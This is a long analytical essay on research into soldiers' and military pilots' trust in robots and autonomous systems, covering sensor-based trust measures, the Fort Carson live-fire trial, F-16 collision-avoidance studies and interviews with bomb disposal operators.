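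The evidence for the pattern is weak. Crowell and colleagues write that heart rate fell as trust in crewmates rose, but their figures show almost no relationship, and the link with breathing was not statistically reliable. The analysis also appears to have treated repeated readings from seven soldiers as if each came from a different person. In a stricter analysis that corrected for thousands of comparisons, no body signal was reliably linked to trust in crewmates, though several were linked to answers to individual questions about the aids.

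Speech was also weakly related to trust. Soldiers used fewer adjectives when they trusted the aids more (a correlation of −0.22), perhaps because they felt less need to describe to each other what the screens already showed. They talked more when they trusted their crewmates more (0.20), but their tone was also more negative (−0.20), the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Perhaps soldiers complain more freely among people they trust. If so, software that treats negative words as a sign of distrust would mistake trust for distrust. Each of these correlations accounts for only about 4 or 5 percent of the variation in trust. How quickly crews hit enemy vehicles after they came into view was not related to trust.

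### Separating trust from workload and fatigue

A soldier's heart may race because he distrusts the robot, because he has just run up a hill or because someone is shooting at him. "Any given signal from our bodies is ambiguous," an Army laboratory researcher told AFCEA, a military communications association. Her answer is to combine several signals. This works if the signals respond to different things. For example, a motion sensor could show that the soldier had been running. Combining signals helps less when stress changes his pulse, sweating and pupils together.

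Fatigue and boredom are just as hard to rule out. In the combat vehicle simulator, soldiers whose pupil size varied more tended to agree more strongly that they could trust the system. But Crowell and colleagues suggest that the aids had left these soldiers with less to do, and that their pupils reflected boredom or tiredness. A monitor trained on this pattern might record a soldier's growing drowsiness as rising trust.

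Researchers could test for this by varying the machine's reliability and the soldiers' workload separately. If a signal changed when workload rose but reliability stayed the same, it would not be a specific sign of trust. Crowell and colleagues recommend experiments of this general kind that manipulate trust while controlling for other influences on the body.

### Models that learn from ratings

Even if a signal passed this test, researchers would still need to check it against another measure of trust, usually a rating. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that slider ratings are not an objective record of trust. Rindfuss and colleagues found close agreement between their slider and Jian's questionnaire, but both measures depend on what people are willing and able to report. If a soldier overstates his trust, a model trained on his ratings will learn to predict the overstatement. If the model's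 estimate later differs from his rating, the difference alone doesn't show which is wrong.

Training the model also requires interrupting participants to ask for ratings, which the sensors were supposed to make unnecessary. In the six-sensor experiment, every version of the model was trained on 160 ratings from each participant before it predicted the rest. One of the candidate measures was also a question, asked after each trial, about how much the participant had relied on the software's recommendation.

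Body signals and logs may be more useful for deciding when to ask soldiers about trust than for measuring it. If an operator suddenly takes over from a robot and his pulse jumps, a researcher can ask him that evening about the moment, rather than guess whether the cause was distrust, fear or a steep hill.

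## Field trials and systems in service

### Live fire at Fort Carson

In 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, fired live ammunition from robotic combat vehicles in the first phase of the Army's Soldier Operational Experiment. Brewer and colleagues measured the soldiers' trust during the trial. Four soldiers formed two crews for a modified armoured fighting vehicle with new cameras and displays. Eight more formed four crews, each controlling an armed robotic vehicle from inside the armoured one. All twelve trained in simulation and then on the real vehicles. During the trial, the soldiers did many tasks by hand that the machines could have done for them.

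In the live-fire test, experienced evaluators timed each robotic-vehicle crew as it dealt with its targets and turned the times into scores. A crew needed at least 70 out of 100 points to qualify in an engagement.

| Crew | Total score (out of 700) | Engagements qualified | Scores below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 689 | 7 of 7 | None |
| 4 | 600 | 6 of 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 685 | 7 of 7 | None |
| 7 | 299 | 3 of 7 | 0, 5, 0 and 0 |

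The crews qualified in 23 of the 28 engagements. Four of the five failures came from crew 7, the least experienced, which was slow to identify and destroy its targets. Brewer and colleagues give crew 3's total as 684, but its seven scores add up to 689.

The soldiers' trust was much lower than these scores might suggest. The table shows the average ratings from the robotic-vehicle crews.

| Rating | Scale | Operators | Gunners |
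|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the cameras and similar aids | 0 to 100 | 25.9 | 50.6 |
| Vehicle is trustworthy | 1 to 7 | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Vehicle is safe | 1 to 7 | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Vehicle is intelligent | 1 to 7 | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Vehicle's autonomous capability | 1 to 7 | 1.43 | 2.00 |

Every rating of the vehicles was below 4, the neutral point. The armoured vehicle's own crews gave the cameras and similar aids middling trust scores, 52.3 from operators and 42.9 from gunners. Soldiers in the same role disagreed widely about these aids, with standard deviations above 30 points.

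Brewer and colleagues suggest that the soldiers worked by hand because the technology was at an early stage and completely new to them. In after-action reviews, soldiers said they were unsure how safe and reliable the systems were. The systems may also have given them too little information about what had gone wrong. But some of the manual driving may have had little to do with trust. For safety, the robotic vehicles could travel only at limited speed in autonomous mode, so a soldier in a hurry had good reason to take over even if he trusted the software.

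The manual work also makes the gunnery scores hard to interpret. If a crew scores 685 while doing much of the job itself, the score shows that its members can shoot but doesn't show that the autonomy deserves more trust. The low ratings may have been well calibrated, since the vehicles were prototypes with technical faults. Researchers would have needed a separate measure of how often each function worked to judge whether they were.

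The gunners' ratings suggest that distrust can spread by word of mouth. The gunners considered the vehicle's self-driving a problem although they never used it, and Brewer and colleagues think the operators they shared a vehicle with may have influenced them. Guo, Yang and Shi added this kind of hearsay to their formula.

The researchers also transcribed four gunnery runs and used software to count types of words. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", made up 6 to 8 percent of what crews said in most runs and about 4 percent in the run with the lowest score, compared with about 2.7 percent in ordinary speech and writing. Better crews talked more about where the target was, where they were aiming and which way the vehicle faced. Brewer and colleagues suggest that such words might indicate trust as well as skill, but they compared the words with gunnery scores. A crew that spots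 targets quickly also has more to describe, so good performance could have led to the extra talk.

### The Wingman programme

The Army had developed this mix of scores, questionnaires and speech analysis in an earlier programme called Wingman, which paired a crewed command vehicle with an armed robotic one. Wingman's research included field gunnery and simulations. Some of the Fort Carson questions came from Wingman, including those on whether the vehicle seemed intelligent, safe and trustworthy.

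One of the simulations, reported in *Team Trust Metrics—Wingman Simulation Study* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2020), tested the measures themselves. Twenty-eight cadets worked in pairs on a virtual gunnery range, with one driving the robotic vehicle and the other operating its weapon. A retired Army master gunner played their commander, and the simulation filled the other two places in the five-person team. Each pair faced five sets of targets that stayed up for 100 seconds and five that stayed up for 50 seconds, the usual time in tests of crewed vehicles.

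The researchers were interested in both trust and cohesion, which is how far team members relate to one another as a group. They knew of no validated scale of cohesion for teams that include machines, so earlier Wingman research had relied on a purpose-made questionnaire about the team's readiness. In the simulation they added video of the cadets' faces, recordings of their speech and a wristband that measured pulse and sweating. However, the wristband's software calculated heart rate incorrectly. The commander's instructions also made up most of the talk, so the researchers could not use methods that compare how team members speak to one another.

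Schaefer and colleagues concluded that neither performance scores nor self-reports fully capture team trust, and recommended combining several kinds of measure. At Fort Carson, for example, the Army might have thought the crews were ready to rely on the vehicles if it had only had the scores. The ratings showed otherwise, and the reviews helped explain why.

### An F-16 that pulls itself up

Fort Carson was a single trial of unfinished machines, but the US Air Force has studied trust in a finished system over several years. That system is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, on its F-16 fighters. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have blacked out in a hard turn. When Auto-GCAS detects that a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control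 to the pilot. Pilots can switch it off, so it protects only those who accept it.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. These pilots cared most that the system avoided false alarms. Its designers had ranked three rules: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid collision. Avoiding collision came third because a system that interfered with missions would be switched off.

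To find out what pilots would count as interference, the designers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The designers used these flights to derive a "nuisance budget", the time between when a takeover stops being annoying and the last moment when a full-strength pull-up would still clear the ground. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot would accept a takeover no earlier than two seconds before that last moment. A system would irritate him if it took over three seconds before that moment, but not if it took over one second before.

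Test pilots also trusted the system because it flew the manoeuvre they had learned, and because two arrowheads on their display moved toward each other as a takeover approached. The arrowheads show pilots how close they are to the ground, and Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use them to fly with less margin than before.

### Three years of pilots' opinions

Test pilots know a system far better than the pilots who receive it later, so the Air Force began a four-year field study of operational pilots in fiscal year 2015. Joseph Lyons, the psychologist who led much of this research, said in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust* that pilots initially disliked a system that takes full control of their aircraft. His team made 13 base visits in the first two years, six of them return visits (Lyons, 2017, *Trust in Automation Research*). The yearly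 results come from *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), a presentation for the Air Force Research Laboratory.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced a takeover.

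In the first year, many pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, and some units flew with it switched off. Early errors added to the uncertainty. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, found that it helped when pilots blamed faults on hardware rather than on the system's judgement. To the researchers' surprise, pilots also said that activations did not damage reputations. A pilot who feared ridicule after every takeover would have had a reason to turn the system off.

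Trust increased in the second year even though pilots grew more concerned about a new kind of nuisance activation. By the third year, a fix was on the way, and pilots could predict the problem and do something about it. This is consistent with the test pilots' emphasis on false alarms, because the designers had removed most of the causes before the system reached ordinary squadrons. It suggests that a known fault with a known remedy harms trust less than an unexplained one.

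Accounts of saved pilots mattered a great deal. The system's first save was over Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. It later saved a foreign student who lost consciousness on a training flight with the Arizona Air National Guard. According to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, the Air Force declassified the cockpit video, and the student and his instructor went to Edwards to meet the engineers. Lyons calls the student's save the tipping point in the second year and says the video later became almost legendary. By April 2017 he had counted four saves since 2014.

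If the activation rate does count pilots, about two-thirds had never experienced a takeover even in the third year, when trust was nearly universal, so their confidence must have come largely from other sources. Some came from practising in training with a related function, which lets a pilot trigger the same recovery by pressing a button and so learn what the manoeuvre feels like. The rest probably came from the arrowheads, instruction and stories. A formula that updates trust only after a person's own successes and failures would miss most of this. Even the version with hearsay treats a colleague's opinion as a number, and a video of a man being saved from death probably affects trust more than such an opinion does.

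The surveys give some support to this account. In both years for which Lyons reports figures, pilots who thought the system performed well trusted it more (correlations of 0.63 and 0.62). After he accounted for the other beliefs, a belief in the system's benefits also predicted trust in the first year, but only perceived performance did in the second. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors*, a 2019 analysis of 142 F-16 pilots' answers, likewise found that usefulness was strongly related to use. Its sample is the same size as the first year's, so these were probably the same pilots and the finding may not be independent evidence.

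The surveys showed little sign that trust made pilots reckless. Agreement with statements such as "Auto-GCAS allows me to fly lower to the ground" correlated only weakly with trust, at 0.14 in the first year and 0.18 in the second, and neither correlation was statistically significant. But pilots may not want to admit to flying lower, and Ho and colleagues found in interviews that the arrowheads could change how pilots flew on operations. Comparing flight recordings from before and after the system was introduced would be a better test.

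The yearly results do not show how any one pilot's trust changed. The number of survey responses fell by almost half, and Lyons lists attrition among the difficulties of the research. If doubtful pilots left their squadrons and new ones arrived who had learned to fly with the system, average trust would rise even if no individual pilot's trust changed. The system also changed, since the researchers passed their findings to its engineers, and the Air Force Reserve Command describes testers working on fixes for problems found in the field. The system's performance, the pilots' training and the stories told about the system all improved during the same three years, and nobody can separate their effects using these figures.

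### A safeguard compared with a teammate

Auto-GCAS is a poor match for the idea of a teammate, even though it can overrule a pilot and so has more authority than many robots. It does one job for a few seconds, has no part in planning the mission and needs nothing from the pilot. A pilot can fly well for years without depending on it. A squad with a scouting robot, by contrast, has to decide every day what to send it to do and whether to act on what it reports.

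For a pilot, trusting Auto-GCAS mostly means leaving it on and not fighting it when it takes over, at the risk of an unwanted pull-up at a bad moment. A soldier who trusts a scouting robot risks walking into a room that it wrongly reported empty. Success is also easier to see with Auto-GCAS. When an F-16 pulls up over rising ground with an unconscious pilot aboard, anyone who watches the video can tell that it would otherwise have crashed. When a robot correctly reports an empty room, the soldiers walk in and nothing happens. Armies should therefore not expect trust in autonomous teammates to grow as it did among F-16 pilots, even if the machines are equally reliable.

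### Autonomous aircraft with a pilot on board

A machine that flies the whole route is closer to a teammate. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, examined about 200 hours of tests with a small two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A pilot could sit on board or supervise from the ground. Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed videos and flight data from 2021 to 2023 and drew curves of their trust, from 0 to 1. They also drew a threshold, the level of trust they needed to let the aircraft continue. When the threshold rose above their trust, a person took over.

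The threshold, meaning the level of trust the task required, changed more than trust did. It was very low during taxiing and rose during take-off, when pilots kept a hand over the switch that disengaged the autopilot. It fell once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure, and it peaked at landing. Trust grew slowly during the long cruise, where the software held its course more precisely than the pilot did. This resembles Webb and Hunt's argument that the trust a task requires can change while the machine stays the same.

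Two episodes show why a takeover is an unreliable sign of distrust. Test pilots sometimes taxied by hand because the software accelerated and braked more gently than they liked, although it was working as its engineers intended. This could also explain some of the manual driving at Fort Carson. In other tests, which deliberately shook the aircraft to measure its stability, pilots accepted stronger motions when they had the controls. They knew that the software could control the motion more finely, but they felt safer controlling it themselves.

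These curves illustrate an idea but cannot test it, because the participants drew them long after the flights, partly by looking at their own hands and at how often they had disengaged the autopilot. The curves' agreement with the takeovers is therefore unsurprising. Several of the paper's authors worked for the company that makes the autopilot, which withheld some technical details as proprietary.

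Breaking Defense (2024) reported that an AI pilot had flown a modified F-16 in real dogfight trials under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which aimed to increase trust in autonomy. Engineers sometimes revised the flight software within a day. This helps to fix faults, but a pilot who learned how the software behaves one day might fly with a different version the next. The article is a press account of officials' growing confidence, which may differ from the confidence of pilots in the cockpit.

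The programme also tried to measure pilots' trust by how they divided their attention. Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, describes giving the pilot a mission commander's task during a semi-automated dogfight and tracking the pilot's gaze. A pilot who trusts the software should monitor it less and do more of the commander's task. Javorsek, an Air Force colonel who had managed research at DARPA, was blunt that such measures were based on very little flying. Makers of self-driving cars had thousands of vehicles and hundreds of millions of miles, whereas the Air Force had one test aircraft, with two more to come, and very few flight hours.

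Nine pilots later did something similar in live flights, managing a mission while an autonomous agent flew their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded glances, mental workload and how often pilots disengaged the agent, but did not determine whether any pilot trusted it too much or too little. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, partly funded by DARPA, Smith and Schnell (2026) then tested an aid that guides pilots' attention. During real combat manoeuvres with simulated agents, which only appeared to be in control, the aid raised trust and performance and reduced workload. The simulated agents had no reliability of their own to compare with the pilots' trust, so the experiment cannot show whether the higher trust was deserved.

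### Directing several aircraft at once

Air forces also want pilots to direct uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside them. Two experiments on this took place in simulators, so participants faced no physical danger.

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four uncrewed aircraft against air defences. In each of four missions, software classified five radar signals as real targets or decoys. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout. Ratings averaged 3.82 in missions where the advice was good or began well, and 2.37 where it was bad or began badly.

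Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust for the rest of a mission, but their design does not establish this. As they describe it, the mission that began well had three good recommendations and two bad ones, while the mission that began badly had two good and three bad. Trust could have been higher in the mission that began well just because more of the advice was right. A fair test would use the same number of good and bad recommendations in both missions and change only the order. The paper's table also gives a different order from the written description for two of the missions. The researchers' employer, which sells military simulators and had built the interface, sponsored the study.

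The other experiment tested whether one bad drone damages trust in the rest. In the study of four simulated drones that de Visser, Momen and colleagues describe, people showed less trust in the three good drones by checking them more often. Experienced fighter pilots seem more discriminating. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, which limited the spread of distrust. If training explains the difference, units could teach soldiers to judge each machine on its own record. However, the two experiments may have differed in more than whether the participants were fighter pilots.

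### Reliance in the war in Ukraine

Ukraine now has the most experience with military robots. Its defence ministry's monthly count of supply and evacuation missions by ground robots more than tripled between January and August 2026. The count measures reliance but is weak evidence of trust, because a brigade may send a robot down a road where drones would kill a driver, whatever its soldiers think of the machine. Most of these robots are also remotely driven, so the count partly reflects reliance on human operators.

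Press accounts and makers' statements are even weaker evidence, because they are more likely to feature a robot that holds a position for six weeks than one that gets stuck in mud on its first morning. The same counts would be more useful if units also recorded the jobs they chose not to give to a robot. Suppose a battalion gives its robots 80 of the 100 supply runs they could do. If that falls to 50 of 100 in the week after a robot is lost with its load, and the roads and weather have not changed, the battalion has probably lost trust in its robots. For drones whose software picks out targets, the equivalent measure would be how often an operator looks again before accepting the software's choice, and whether that changes after a mistake.

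### Access, sponsors and missing comparisons

Almost all of this research needs the cooperation of the organisations that buy or build the machines. Lyons and colleagues write that they could not have done their interviews without it, and that they had to work around test pilots' schedules. Even when an organisation cooperates, the results may not all be published. Air Combat Command asked Lyons's team to include about 70 F-22 pilots in the field study, but his public presentation gives only the F-16 results.

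Sponsors usually want soldiers to use the systems they have paid for. Konaev and colleagues observe that US defence researchers have done less to study trust than to build it into systems. Lyons advises programmes to "own the narrative" by sharing videos of successes, though he also tells them to share failures. A sponsor's interest influences which questions researchers ask. A programme set up to increase trust has less reason to look for pilots who already trust the machine too much. But that interest does not make a finding false, and the Army's own laboratory published the very low ratings from Fort Carson.

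The lack of comparison groups is easier to fix. At Fort Carson, no crew did the same gunnery without the autonomous functions, so the low ratings might reflect faulty displays and unfamiliar cameras as much as autonomy. Four crews would have been too few to divide anyway. The F-16 study had hundreds of pilots, so the Air Force could have shown the student's video to some squadrons a few months before the others and compared how many pilots in each left the system on. This would have avoided withholding a system that saves lives from half the pilots, which would have been indefensible.

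## Interviews about emotion and the perception of robots

The ratings from Fort Carson show that operators distrusted their vehicles, but an average of 1.57 out of 7 doesn't show whether they were afraid of the vehicle, annoyed by it or just unsure what it would do next. Interviews let soldiers explain such feelings in their own words. Much of the writing on soldiers' attachment to robots traces back to one set of interviews with US bomb disposal personnel, which Carpenter (2013) conducted for *The Quiet Professional*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington.

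### Twenty-three bomb disposal specialists

Carpenter recruited 22 men and one woman in 2011 through social media, flyers and other participants, and paid each of them $35. They were 22 to 49 years old and had served for 13 years on average, and 15 of them were in the Army. All had used robots in the field. She excluded people who had worked only with drones or fully autonomous robots. Operators steered the participants' robots from a distance to inspect bombs and take them apart, so the interviews provide little evidence about trust in a machine's own decisions.

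Each session took place in a coffee shop or over Skype and lasted about an hour, including a 40-minute interview. Carpenter asked 12 standard questions and added follow-ups. She asked participants to tell a memorable story about working with robots and to describe how they felt about the robot they had worked with longest. She also asked them to define a robot at the start and again at the end, in case they had changed their minds.

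She and a colleague then separately labelled passages of the transcripts, starting from 38 categories based on earlier research. They compared their labels before grouping them into themes. Two serving bomb disposal specialists checked the findings. One of them, reading his own interview, asked her to soften his remark that you "always" have problems with robots to say that you "can" have them.

### Tools with names

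Asked to define a robot, all 23 participants used words such as "tool", "device", "machine" or "mechanical". Yet many talked about their own robots as if the robots were alive. Brady (the names are pseudonyms) called his robot Elly and coaxed her along from the controls. Wade called his robot Fido because he looked after it like a dog, and a colleague named Edison called his robot Ed. Connor's team slept in their truck five or six nights a week towards the end of their tour, with the robot in the aisle. The youngest member named it Danielle so he would have a woman to cuddle at night. After an explosion destroyed Danielle, the team voted on names for the robots that replaced it.

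The interviews suggest that soldiers are more likely to name a robot the longer they work with it. Naming also depends on the team. Jed, a Navy team leader, said that a younger team full of pranksters had named its robots, while an older team never thought of it. Carpenter does not report how many of the 23 interviewees had named a robot, so her interviews help explain why soldiers do it but don't show how common it is.

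Naming a robot did not lead participants to treat it as a comrade. They described other bomb disposal specialists as family and relied on their advice and judgement, but they rarely expected anything similar from a robot. Carpenter calls their mixed attitude the Robot Accommodation Dilemma. They knew the robot was a machine, but had no settled way to behave towards a machine that moved about and took risks in their place. One way they dealt with this was to joke about it.

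Participants also described the robot as part of themselves. David called it an extension of his hands. Simon, a Marine, said you could tell an operator's attitudes from how the robot worked, and Jed's ideal robot was an avatar with all his own abilities. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* proposes, as theory, that drone operators' equipment similarly becomes an extension of their senses and movements. If this is true, trust is harder to measure, because an operator who experiences a robot as his own hands may answer a question about trusting it by judging his own skill.

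### Frustration and pride

Aaron, an Army sergeant, said that if his team felt anything towards a robot, it was anger and frustration. The radio link often dropped, and sometimes a robot would start spinning in circles for no reason he could find. Sarah, also in the Army, sometimes lost contact for two or three seconds and no longer knew which way the robot was facing. She learned to take a breath, turn the cameras and start again. Mino, in the Air Force, had a robot that would run out of battery or swerve out of control and knock things over. He never had much confidence in using it in a real emergency.

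Participants still wanted to use robots whenever they could. Jeremy, an Army team leader, said he liked them a lot, because without one he would have to put on a bomb suit and walk up to the device himself. So he could send a robot every time even if he expected it to get stuck.

When soldiers expressed pride in the interviews, it was mostly in belonging to a small and demanding profession. But Nature World News (2013) reports that some of the soldiers felt a robot's limitations reflected badly on them. This makes sense if they saw the robot as an extension of themselves. Such a feeling could distort trust, because an operator who blames his own driving for a fault may keep trusting a defective robot, or keep quiet about the fault so that his team does not think him clumsy.

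### Losing a robot, and risking one

When a bomb destroyed one of Jed's robots, he was angry that someone had blown it up and a little melancholy that it had "given its life" to save him. He realised that he was closer to having to get out of the truck himself. Above all, he was relieved that the bomb had hit the robot and not his team. "Poor little fella," he added. Ben, in the Air Force, felt some loss when a robot was damaged, but nothing close to what he would feel for a wounded friend. After a bomb went off on another operator's robot, someone put up a sign with the operator's name, asking why he had killed it.

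These feelings would matter most if they made soldiers reluctant to send a robot into danger, but Carpenter reports that they did not affect operators' decisions. One participant, Rashad, said that the whole reason for using robots was that they were expendable. Brady's answer was "yes and no". He would always send the robot rather than a person, but after four months with one robot he did not want to lose it. He was somewhat attached to it, but mostly for a practical reason, since each robot has its own quirks and he would have to learn a new one.

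The evidence for this finding is weak. The question about risking the robot was not one of the 12 standard questions, and Carpenter doesn't say how many people answered it. She also concedes that she had less information about whether social feelings towards robots influenced decisions. Participants mostly compared losing a robot with losing a person, which is an easy choice. A better test would involve a suspicious bag that is probably harmless. An operator attached to the robot might spend an extra half hour looking for a way to spare it while his team waits in the open.

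### Robot funerals in the press

The findings in the thesis do not include a funeral for a robot. The story comes from the University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, a press feature that quotes Carpenter as saying that soldiers would call a disabled robot "poor little guy" or say they'd had a funeral for it. She may well have heard this, but the quotation does not show how many soldiers said it or what they did. A funeral could mean a gathering of upset people or a joke like the sign about the dead robot.

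The claim that soldiers' feelings about robots affect missions has a similar history. In the same 2013 feature, Carpenter worried that soldiers might hesitate to use a robot they felt was more than a tool, particularly once robots looked more like people or animals. PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) presented an effect on outcomes as her conclusion. Later, *Feeling with a robot* cited her thesis to say that soldiers might endanger themselves to save a robot, though it called the evidence anecdotal. The participants who discussed this choice in the thesis said nearly the opposite, that they sent robots to keep people out of danger.

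### Pilots as parents

Operators of bomb disposal robots had little reason to wonder about a robot's ethics, because the robots do what their operators tell them. Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023) asked 14 US Air Force pilots about ethics in interviews for *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*. The pilots saw themselves as parents of a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for what it did and might still trust it after an unethical act. Once they considered the machine mature, they would probably lose trust in it after the same act.

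Suppose an uncrewed aircraft attacks a target too close to civilians. A pilot who thinks the software is still learning might blame himself for giving it the job and go on working with it. If he thought it had finished learning, he would be more likely to decide that he couldn't trust it. But the aircraft might be equally likely to repeat the mistake in either case. Forgiving software because it is still learning is therefore a poor way to calibrate trust, unless the pilot also gives it easier or less dangerous work in the meantime. It is also hard to say when software has finished learning, since an update can change its behaviour overnight.

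Before trusting the machine again, the pilots would want to understand how it had reached its decision, but they doubted they could. They would also expect it to show that it was improving, or at least planned to. Lopez and colleagues point out that the pilots saw their future teammate both as a child that could not bear moral responsibility and as a machine too complex to understand. The two views are compatible, but they put the pilot in a difficult position, because he accepts responsibility for behaviour he may be unable to predict or explain.

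The pilots were describing what they would do, and people may be less forgiving when a machine actually misbehaves. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, participants joined focus groups after working with a simulated AI teammate that committed ethical violations. The violations lowered their trust, and neither an apology nor a denial restored it. However, participants still thought they could trust the teammate to do its tasks. They seem to have separated its competence from its morals, much as the Multidimensional Measure of Trust does. These results are a reason not to count on the leniency the pilots described, but they do not contradict it, because the pilots were talking about a machine that was still learning.

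### A test pilot and robot crews in Ukraine

In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) writes as the first US Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed ones. When he handed control to the software with a single keystroke, his job changed from pilot to "something like a dog handler". On its first live flight in one of these aircraft, the software had to hold a height and speed and stay inside an area on the map. It made an inappropriate turn, and he ordered it onto a heading the team had planned in advance.

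Search's instinct as a test pilot was to stop whenever a machine surprised him. He now argues that operators must learn to tell whether a surprising machine is smart or broken, because they want it to find solutions they would not have thought of. The pilots whom Lopez and colleagues interviewed hoped to do this by understanding the machine's processing. Search would rely more on probability and use simulators to map how reliably the software performs each task under different conditions. A pilot could then match his trust to the software's record without following its reasoning. But Search acknowledges that the probabilities would be hard to work out and that data may be better in training than in combat. He is also arguing for a new Air Force manual, and readers of an essay cannot ask him about flights he left out.

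The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* quotes a remark that there is no need to feel for a ground robot, which is just "a hunk of iron". One remark cannot show what most crews feel, and Carpenter's participants could call a robot both a tool and a poor little fella within moments. But Ukrainian crews may have less time to grow attached. Mukhina's *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (2026) reports that robots near the city of Kupiansk now last three or four missions, where they used to last 12 to 15. If affection depends on months with the same machine, few of these robots survive long enough to inspire it. Researchers could test this by interviewing these crews and crews whose robots work in quieter sectors, then comparing their answers.

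### Between tool and teammate

Some of Carpenter's participants thought their view of robots had changed. Ben had given robots little thought before his training, but came to see them almost as team members. Jed said affection grew over time, as a robot did more of the work that could have killed him. Soldiers may also get the idea that robots are teammates from the Army. Carpenter describes a 2010 recruitment video in which a sergeant introduces a robot as the fourth member of his three-man team.

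In a study using a simulated motorcade mission, researchers expected people to see a robot that detected weapons as an advanced tool and a robot that read facial expressions as a human-like partner. Participants' existing attitudes predicted their trust in the robot that read facial expressions better than their trust in the one that detected weapons. The researchers took this to mean that participants were drawing on their ideas about robots as teammates.

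This evidence is indirect, because an attitude can predict trust without showing how a person thinks of the robot at that moment. Judging a stranger's intentions is also harder than detecting a gun, so participants may have fallen back on their general attitudes because they were less sure what the robot could do. Some of the people Carpenter interviewed saw their robot as both a tool and a teammate. Brady called his robot part of the family, but also said he would not miss it much because his team had spares. A study that sorts soldiers into those who see a tool and those who see a teammate could not classify him.

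Expectations can even change how people describe human teammates. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* reports interviews with 46 teams after a simulated task. Every team member was human, but the researchers had led some participants to believe that one or more of the others were autonomous. These participants described their teamwork differently from the rest. A soldier who complains in an interview that a machine ignores the rest of the team may therefore be reporting what he expected of a machine as well as what it did.

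### Fear, frustration and affection

Fear could affect trust by narrowing a soldier's attention. Rashad said that in an emergency his whole mind went to the job and everything else "goes out the window". But when his vehicle was ambushed and he had little to do, his mind wandered. An operator concentrating on a bomb might overlook the robot's low-battery warning, which would be a failure to use its information, or might accept its report without checking it, which could be overreliance. Fear might therefore increase or decrease reliance. The interviews offer some evidence that danger narrows attention, but none that this changes trust.

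The link between frustration and trust has more support, since participants themselves connected repeated small faults with low confidence. It is still unclear whether frustration itself lowered their trust. Mino's robot kept failing, so he had good reason to distrust it even if he had stayed calm. To separate the effect of frustration from that of the faults, researchers would need operators who had seen the same faults but differed in how much the faults annoyed them. If the more annoyed operators trusted the robot less, that would suggest emotion affects trust beyond the effect of the faults.

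The idea that soldiers excuse a robot's failures because they are fond of it has the least evidence. West Point cadets who found a robot more likable tended to trust it more, but the survey could not show which came first. Brady was fond of Elly and knew that each robot had its quirks, but he did not say that his fondness made him overlook them. The pilots came closest to excusing a machine's failures, but they spoke of a parent's responsibility, and they were imagining the failures. Affection could instead help soldiers notice faults, since a soldier who washes a robot after each mission and keeps its batteries charged, as some participants did, may notice a loose part before anyone else.

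### Strengths and faults of a single interview

Interviews are particularly good at uncovering reasons. If Brady had said on a questionnaire that he would be reluctant to lose his robot, a researcher might have counted this as affection and missed the weeks of practice he would have to repeat. Interviews can also turn up things the researcher did not think to ask about. Carpenter had no standard question about good communication between people, but participants kept raising the subject, and it became one of her two main themes.

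Interviews also depend on memory, and some participants were describing events from years earlier. People can also invent explanations as they talk. When Carpenter asked Jed why some robots were "he" and others "she", he said he hadn't really thought about it before, then suggested that married men had male robots and single men had female ones, although he had worked with only two single operators. His theory may be right, but he seems to have come up with it during the interview.

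The choice of participants creates other problems. People who join a study through friends are likely to share some of their friends' opinions. Several qualified volunteers deployed before Carpenter could interview them, so the study lost people who were about to work with robots in the field. Some of her recruitment notices said the study was about human-robot "teamwork", which could have attracted soldiers who already thought of robots as teammates, or suggested the idea to those who did not.

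Loyalty to the unit could bias the answers too. Participants prided themselves on setting their emotions aside until a job was over. A specialist who had hesitated to risk a robot might not admit it to an outsider, and he would have even more reason to protect a colleague who had done the same. The finding that attachment did not affect decisions is especially vulnerable to this bias, because it matches the answer expected of a professional.

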